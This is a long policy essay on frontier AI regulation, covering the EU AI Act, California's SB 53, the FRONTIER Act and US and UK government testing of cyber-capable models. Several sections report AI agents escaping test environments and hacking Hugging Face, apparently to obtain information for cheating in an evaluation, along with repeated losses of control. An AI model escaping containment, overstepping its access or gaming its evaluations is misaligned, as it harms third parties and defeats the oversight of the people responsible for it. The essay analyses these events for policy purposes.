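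This suited the AI of the time, most of which did one job, but it suits general-purpose models badly. The same model can draft a letter, screen a CV and look for flaws in software, so its maker can't say in advance which of these it is for. The Commission had evidence that such models could succeed. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and it could already do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Member states began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, but most of the rules on them came after ChatGPT.

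In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn and wanted companies to write their own codes of conduct instead. In December the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties, and the Act became law in 2024.

Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by deliberately attacking them. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

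### Computation as a legal threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a limit called a *compute threshold*. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would reach it in about 12 days. They would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order, but the later American laws use the same threshold.

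Computation appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an official can tell whether a model falls under the rule without testing it. The rule can therefore apply before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

Under the Act, a model that reaches the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the number without a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools"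 and advised governments to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the number.

### Delays and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The Commission's code of practice, meant to help companies comply, came out two months late, only weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The rules on high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Even on the original timetable, the duties that legislators added last were due to take effect first. Starting early did little for the uses the Commission had understood best, because companies can't easily follow a rule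 about data quality until someone has defined good data.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their suppliers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers took effect five years and four months after the proposal and three years and eight months after ChatGPT. This makes the three-year build time in the invented example look optimistic, especially since the EU already had a draft law when ChatGPT appeared.

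### Does the Act cover an agent that escapes from a test?

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic has also disclosed that agents left its test environments. By October the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month.

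Some lawyers think the Act does not reach these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent that escapes and breaks into another company's computers does not fit that definition.

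The Commission could also argue from its 2025 guidelines, which treat whatever a supplier does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. If an experimental version was developed from a model already on sale, the supplier's duty to manage that model's risks may also cover the experiment. This argument would not apply to an entirely new model.

AI experiments can now be dangerous in themselves, as gene therapy experiments can. The AI Act's exemption for research made sense when a model in a laboratory could hurt nobody outside it. The drafters assumed that the danger began with the sale, as it does for most products.

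### China's deep synthesis rules

China issued rules on AI-generated content five days before ChatGPT appeared. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published them with two ministries on November 25, 2022, and they took effect in January 2023. The rules covered "deep synthesis," the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Regulators worried mainly about deepfakes, which are convincing forgeries of real people. Providers had to verify their users' identities, label content that might mislead the public and obtain consent from anyone whose face or voice a user edited. Providers of services that could influence public opinion also had to register their algorithms with the government.

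The definition included text, so on paper the existing rules already covered chatbots. Regulators still published a draft of new rules for generative AI in April 2023. The existing duties were designed for forged videos and did not address training data or chatbots that made things up. The draft required training data and output to be accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, in force from August 2023, required only effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so it has much the same gap as the European Act.

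China had binding rules for chatbots less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, far sooner than Europe. It moved quickly partly because its regulators did not need a parliament's agreement. They also had an algorithm register, which they had set up for recommendation software and reused twice. As with the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in the 1980s, officials had prepared for the wrong danger, but part of what they had built was useful for the next one.

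### Why California chose to collect evidence first

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of the later bill, he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they produced the California report in June 2025.

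Bommasani and colleagues argued that legislators should not wait for harm before acting. They accepted as evidence the history of other technologies, simulations, and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, as well as observed harm. They warned that early decisions can shape a technology for decades, as happened with the internet. But they found that the public knew very little about how companies built and tested their models.

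Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". Because companies know the most about their own models, the government lets them design their own safety practices, but it requires them to publish those practices and gives outsiders the means to check them. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and a system for reporting harm after release so that regulators could see where existing powers were enough and where they needed new ones.

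*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, presents this as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because the first law generates evidence for later ones. This is close to what Leicht and Winter and Bullock recommended, which was to gather information first and write detailed rules later.

### What SB 53 requires

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rebuilt another of his bills around the working group's advice, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. FPF's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

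California's law covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents, and developers must update it every year. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a report on what the model can do.

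Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in using models internally. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, whereas a company with $10 billion in revenue could face a $300 million fine under the European Act.

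California's AI law bars companies from punishing whistleblowers who report a catastrophic danger, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. Contractors, and engineers on other teams who notice something alarming, have much weaker protection. This makes the law less useful as a source of evidence, since nobody can predict which employee will notice a problem first.

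### The first year of SB 53

California's AI safety law required companies to publish commitments, and outsiders soon began checking whether companies kept them. In May 2026, OpenAI published its framework, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times by assigning no tiers to GPT-5.6's preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the documents OpenAI published with these models.

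OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy and rated Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks "critical", the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that policy has no category for loss of control. No court has ruled on the accusation, but the watchdog could make it only because the law required OpenAI to put its promises in writing. Companies can still reduce their risk of a violation by promising less because, as the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

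When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat in an internal evaluation, and they injured nobody. Legislators had written the definition with disasters in mind, so it excluded smaller incidents that might be early signs of them.

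A broader definition would have helped only partly, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it began. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were getting out.

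California learned more by using older powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although Bonta says the company refused to describe most of them. On November 16 he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

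The lawsuit supports Chesterman's view that existing law covers more than people suppose, and also shows the limits of relying on that law. Bonta could demand documents about a known attack, but he had no routine source of reports on the incidents before it. If companies had been reporting each loss of control since January, officials might have known about dozens by July.

### Revising the law

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training and evaluating models, and to tighten security. This would address the failure to notice the Hugging Face attack. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it might also hold back competitors,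 because companies with less money would find the safeguards harder to afford. The change could have both effects, and the state could reduce the second by limiting the duty to companies testing models with dangerous abilities.

Newsom ordered a review on September 18, and his officials published their recommendations two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them. The state would set minimum standards instead of letting companies choose their own. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would report more kinds of incidents. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

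These proposals go further than SB 1047 in some respects, but they are now based on a record of actual incidents. In that sense the plan worked, since the state began with disclosure, learned where disclosure fell short and proposed stronger rules within eleven months of the law taking effect. But this happened largely because of the Hugging Face attack, and officials learned little about the attack from the new reporting system.

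Changing the law will take longer. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Felix Moses, 2026) notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. A bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, eighteen months after the attack, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat it as urgent. California has passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for approving independent verifiers, with criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029.

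### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law, SB 53. That version went beyond disclosure and would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and will have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, and all three laws require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

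The similarity between the state laws makes compliance easier for companies, but it also spreads California's mistakes. If several states copy the same definition of an incident, they will all miss the same events. New York's staffed office could become the more useful difference between the laws, because someone has to read the frameworks and notice when a promised assessment is missing, as a nonprofit did in California.

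### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including them. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a system that would cover developers starting at 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on larger ones. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, much as in California. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would enforce the law and could change the threshold by rule.

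The largest developers would also have to hire federally licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards continually. SB 53 mostly leaves such checks to volunteers. Using private auditors would also move some of the expertise outside government, where salaries are higher, and might ease the recruitment problem that slowed the FDA's gene therapy office. But the auditors would have a reason to please the developers who pay them, so much depends on whether the Commerce Department has enough experts of its own to judge the auditors and withdraw licences.

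| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of passing it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the company may contest | Basic duties, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | Duties that grow with the developer's size |
| Who can change it | The Commission | The legislature | The Commerce Department |
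| Outside checks | The Commission can evaluate models | No audit required | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers |

### Whether federal law should override state law

The main dispute in Congress is whether a federal law should replace the state ones. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and models, unlike taxis, routinely cross state lines. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, but a state might be able to read the reports without having the authority to act on them.

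Opponents of overriding state law fear that a weak federal standard would be worse than none. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough. In 2025, several companies had said that their models posed growing biological risks, and criminals had used AI models in cyberattacks. If Congress had copied SB 53 that year and barred the states from going further, California could not now add the rules it thinks are missing.

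The history of driverless cars supports opponents of a federal law that would override state AI laws. If the SELF DRIVE Act had become law, California might have been unable to suspend Cruise's permits in 2023. A federal AI law could preserve such powers by setting minimum requirements that states may exceed, but this would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

The bill expires when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. They had won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and the firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The bill has backers in both parties, and Barmann reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported comprehensive federal legislation. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster,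 and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), by Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith, suggests that a federal standard is possible but that differing state laws will remain.

A Democratic majority may also want a stronger bill than the one Obernolte agreed to. A stronger bill could be more useful but less likely to pass. If Congress deadlocks, the states will continue to write the American rules.

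### Did these laws come too early?

In December 2024, Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had tried to regulate technologies that did not yet exist. To win support for strict rules, they had to describe vivid dangers, and when a danger was slow to appear, politicians became less willing to believe the next warning. He thought this had happened with AI-assisted bioweapons. Early rules also create paperwork and discourage investment immediately, while their benefits are invisible if they work. This unites opponents, who then stay organised for the next bill.

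Leicht would have put the political effort into public institutions such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, which could build expertise and credibility until the dangers were easier to demonstrate. He admitted that his argument weakens if AI advances in sudden jumps, with no moderate accident as a warning.

Events since then support part of Leicht's case. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of visible but limited harm he was waiting for, and within two months Newsom, who had vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, was asking for ways to shut models down. But the damage to later legislation was smaller than Leicht feared. California enacted SB 53 only a year after SB 1047 failed, and OpenAI went from opposing the law to asking for more. Also, nobody could have known in 2024 that the first widely noticed escape would injure no one.

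Wiener draws the opposite lesson and told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047. Its audits and shutdown requirement might have made OpenAI more careful, but there is no way to test this, and a shutdown capability helps little if the developer learns of the attack from the victim.

Defenders of SB 53 say it avoids the usual drawbacks of acting early because it requires disclosure without restricting the technology itself. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for leaving room to experiment, and AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both organisations usually favour light regulation, and AEI also published Rinehart's argument for waiting. Their support suggests that even people who value the option to wait can accept a law that collects information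 in the meantime.

Critics have also worried that these laws would cover too many firms. Opponents of SB 1047 included start-ups and academics who develop open-source AI, and Leicht noted that they kept opposing the bill even after its sponsors made concessions. A compute threshold tends to catch more companies as chips get cheaper, so one that covers two or three leaders today may cover dozens of ordinary firms in a few years. SB 53's revenue test largely addresses this by exempting start-ups with little income from the heaviest duties. But it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, even if its model is among the most dangerous.

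A better answer is to let officials change the threshold, as the EU's Commission can and the Commerce Department could under the FRONTIER Act, provided they also lower it when smaller models become more capable. But changing the threshold would not have brought the Hugging Face attack into California's reports, because OpenAI was already well within the law's scope and the mistake was in the definition of an incident. A legislature that expects to be wrong about the technology would need to let officials revise that definition too.

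## Claude Mythos and the government testing bodies, 2023 to 2026

California's law depends mostly on what companies publish about their own models. Governments can also test the models, and Britain and the United States set up bodies to do so in 2023. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Security teams want such a tool to repair flaws first, but attackers could use it just as well. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release to the public and tightly limited access to it, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

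### The British evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body that tests models but has no power to block them. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years before Mythos. The institute built harder tests as the models improved. It started by questioning chatbots, then moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text, and later built simulated networks.

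Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. One of the simulated networks is harder because the attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

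Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is better evidence of progress because it uses every attempt, including the failures.

The institute's simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers also gave it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly protected systems once it had access. It could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the result shows little about its skill with industrial equipment. The tests may also have underestimated the model, which was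 still making progress when it reached its computation limit.

This evaluation is a reasonable candidate for AI's first validated success at finding and exploiting software flaws, since the institute did not make the model. A government confirmed the result with its own tests, whereas governments learned of the first clear success in gene therapy from the doctors who achieved it, and of the weaknesses of high-frequency trading from a crash. If Britain had founded the institute in April 2026, the staff would have had to build the simulated network before they could test anything on it.

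### American preparations

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, named this danger almost two and a half years before Mythos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered models that could seriously threaten security, for example through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers report to the government what they were training, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. Until officials wrote guidance on testing, the reports had to include any tests of whether a model could find software flaws and write code to exploit them.

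Officials foresaw the harm while there was still time to prepare, which Collingridge would not have expected. But President Trump revoked the order, and with it the duty to report, within days of returning to office in January 2025.

It is hard to say what harm the revocation did in this case, because Anthropic announced the model's abilities itself, and a reporting duty matters most when a company would rather not disclose. The duty also covered only models above the order's compute threshold, which was lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

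The Trump administration kept the testing body that the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI focuses on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. It found that DeepSeek's model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). On May 5, 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, the Commerce Department said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test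 their models before release.

### How much CAISI could do

CAISI had a budget of about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute had almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. The $50 million a year in the invented example falls between the two budgets.

CAISI also faced limits other than money. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, Gizmodo reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In a letter to the White House, *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd praised the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects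 government networks, but asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing. He argued that researchers and companies could build on open findings, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe software.

Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is imperfect evidence, because CAISI may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish. The British institute also has closer ties to the rest of its government than CAISI does. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend against cyberattacks.

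The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft bill would have authorised $100 million. Transformer points out that more money would not require anyone to listen to CAISI's findings.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House spent eight weeks deciding how to respond to Mythos. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) reported that a draft order would have given agencies 90 days to test each model. Trump was due to sign an order in May with the heads of AI companies present, but he cancelled the event at short notice, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness.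 Several of the executives had been unable to attend because they were invited so late, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026).

Trump signed a narrower version of the executive order on June 2. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, his adviser David Sacks had secured a 30-day testing period, kept the scheme voluntary and limited it to advanced models.

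Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a process that works as follows:

1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
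3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems early.

The section ends with a statement that it must not be read as a licensing requirement. A company could therefore ignore the process, or take part and release its model regardless of what the government's tests found.

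The order gave agencies 60 days to design all this, far less time than Europe took to write the AI Act, but a voluntary process doesn't need a legislature's approval. The agencies might also struggle to do the work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, wrote that staff cuts had eliminated decades of cybersecurity expertise there, and that the order did not explain how they would staff the new work. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks. CAISI also had experience with biological and chemical risks, but section 3 gives its parent agency only a consulting role.

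The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for having the director of the NSA both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it. If the standard is wrong, nobody outside can tell. The federation proposed that government-funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and defence contracts, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take time and money, but it would allow some independent checking without making the tests public.

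### The export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of its stronger Mythos 5 model. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the department had used national security export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

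Two weeks later the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. On June 30, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls and that Fable 5 was available again. Fortune reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

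CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. Transformer describes the treasury secretary, the president's chief of staff, several business leaders and Sacks competing for influence. The government had the expertise to judge the model and the authority to restrict it, but no procedure for using that expertise to decide on restrictions.

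Anthropic objected to how the government had handled the matter, but said in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a process set out in law, based on "technical facts". Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the directive prevented serious harm or was a false alarm that left customers without service for 18 days.

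### The unpublished framework

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, as *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out, but the White House disclosed it only to participating companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

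Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. A mixed group of officials would run the review, with no single office in charge.

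The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. This is a serious gap, because a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall an open one from thousands of private computers. If testing before release is worthwhile, it matters most for open models. The administration may have accepted the gap to avoid holding back American open models, but these can be as dangerous as closed ones.

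If the government published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn what officials considered dangerous. These reasons for secrecy do not explain why the rules for taking part are also secret. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the reasons behind the export controls, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

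The scheme may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving customers one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

### Was it preparation or the company's choice?

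The table shows how long the American response took.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public | 0 |
| May 5 | CAISI announces three new testing agreements | 28 |
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order | 56 |
| June 12 | Export controls take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | 66 |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces the return of Fable 5 | 84 |
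| August 1 | Deadline for the voluntary framework | 116 |

Early preparation helped governments understand what had happened. Without the British tests, officials would have had to rely on Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in impressive results and will eventually have a reason to play down dangerous ones. The institute had run similar exercises on models released since 2022, so it could also show how quickly models had improved. It could tell organisations which precautions to take, such as installing security updates promptly and controlling who has access to their systems.

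It is much less clear that preparation gave governments control. No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, and the British institute could not have stopped a release. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone on April 7, the institute's evaluation would have described a tool that attackers already had. The United States needed eight weeks to agree on even a voluntary process, and it had that time because Anthropic chose to withhold the model.

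The export controls complicate this argument. They came within days of Fable 5's public release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, the government might have stopped it just as quickly, under a law that long predates such models. But the controls worked only because Anthropic kept the models on its own servers and obeyed at once. They would have been much weaker against a company that had already published its model for download.

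The response therefore seems to have depended on both Britain's early start, which produced reliable information, and Anthropic's decision, which gave governments time to use it. The information was still worth its price. If the institute costs somewhat under $90 million a year, Britain spent perhaps $200 million before the first validated success, and a single successful attack on a large company can cost that much. But the same spending would have achieved much less if the first developer to succeed had been careless or had wanted to publish its model.

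Later events suggest that Anthropic is not the only developer willing to limit access to its models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that only trusted testers would initially get GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyberattack abilities. Both companies were preparing to go public and wanted to reassure investors and governments. A developer under different commercial pressure might not limit access, and the British institute expects other models to reach the same level.

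### The cryptography dispute

A second test came from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Most of it relies on problems too hard for any existing computer to solve in a useful time. In July Anthropic reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

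In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they saw no immediate threat to the public.

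The NSA had meanwhile asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and restrict any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to the New York Times and notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had made similar reports to the government, though to a lesser extent. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

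Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research and use it, and the companies are responsible for their own security. The risk of theft is a good reason to limit who knows about a weakness while others repair it, but a weaker reason to stop looking, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and someone else may find them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the two companies cite in their statement, opposed slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Another cryptographer, Matthew Green, had argued in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its cryptography and flaws found now could shape the replacements (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception if AI undermined every hard problem that cryptographers rely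 on. That has not happened so far, since the companies say that the new federal standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected.

Those standards are the best evidence in this case for starting early. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first final standards in 2024, because it expected quantum computers to break the old methods one day. Nobody had built such a computer when AI models found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. As with gene therapy, officials could use work done against one danger to deal with another. Companies now only need to install the new methods, though that still takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now but are now aiming for the first half of 2027.

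The government's public warnings were less orderly. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit today. Nobody had published the details, so readers had to work that out for themselves.

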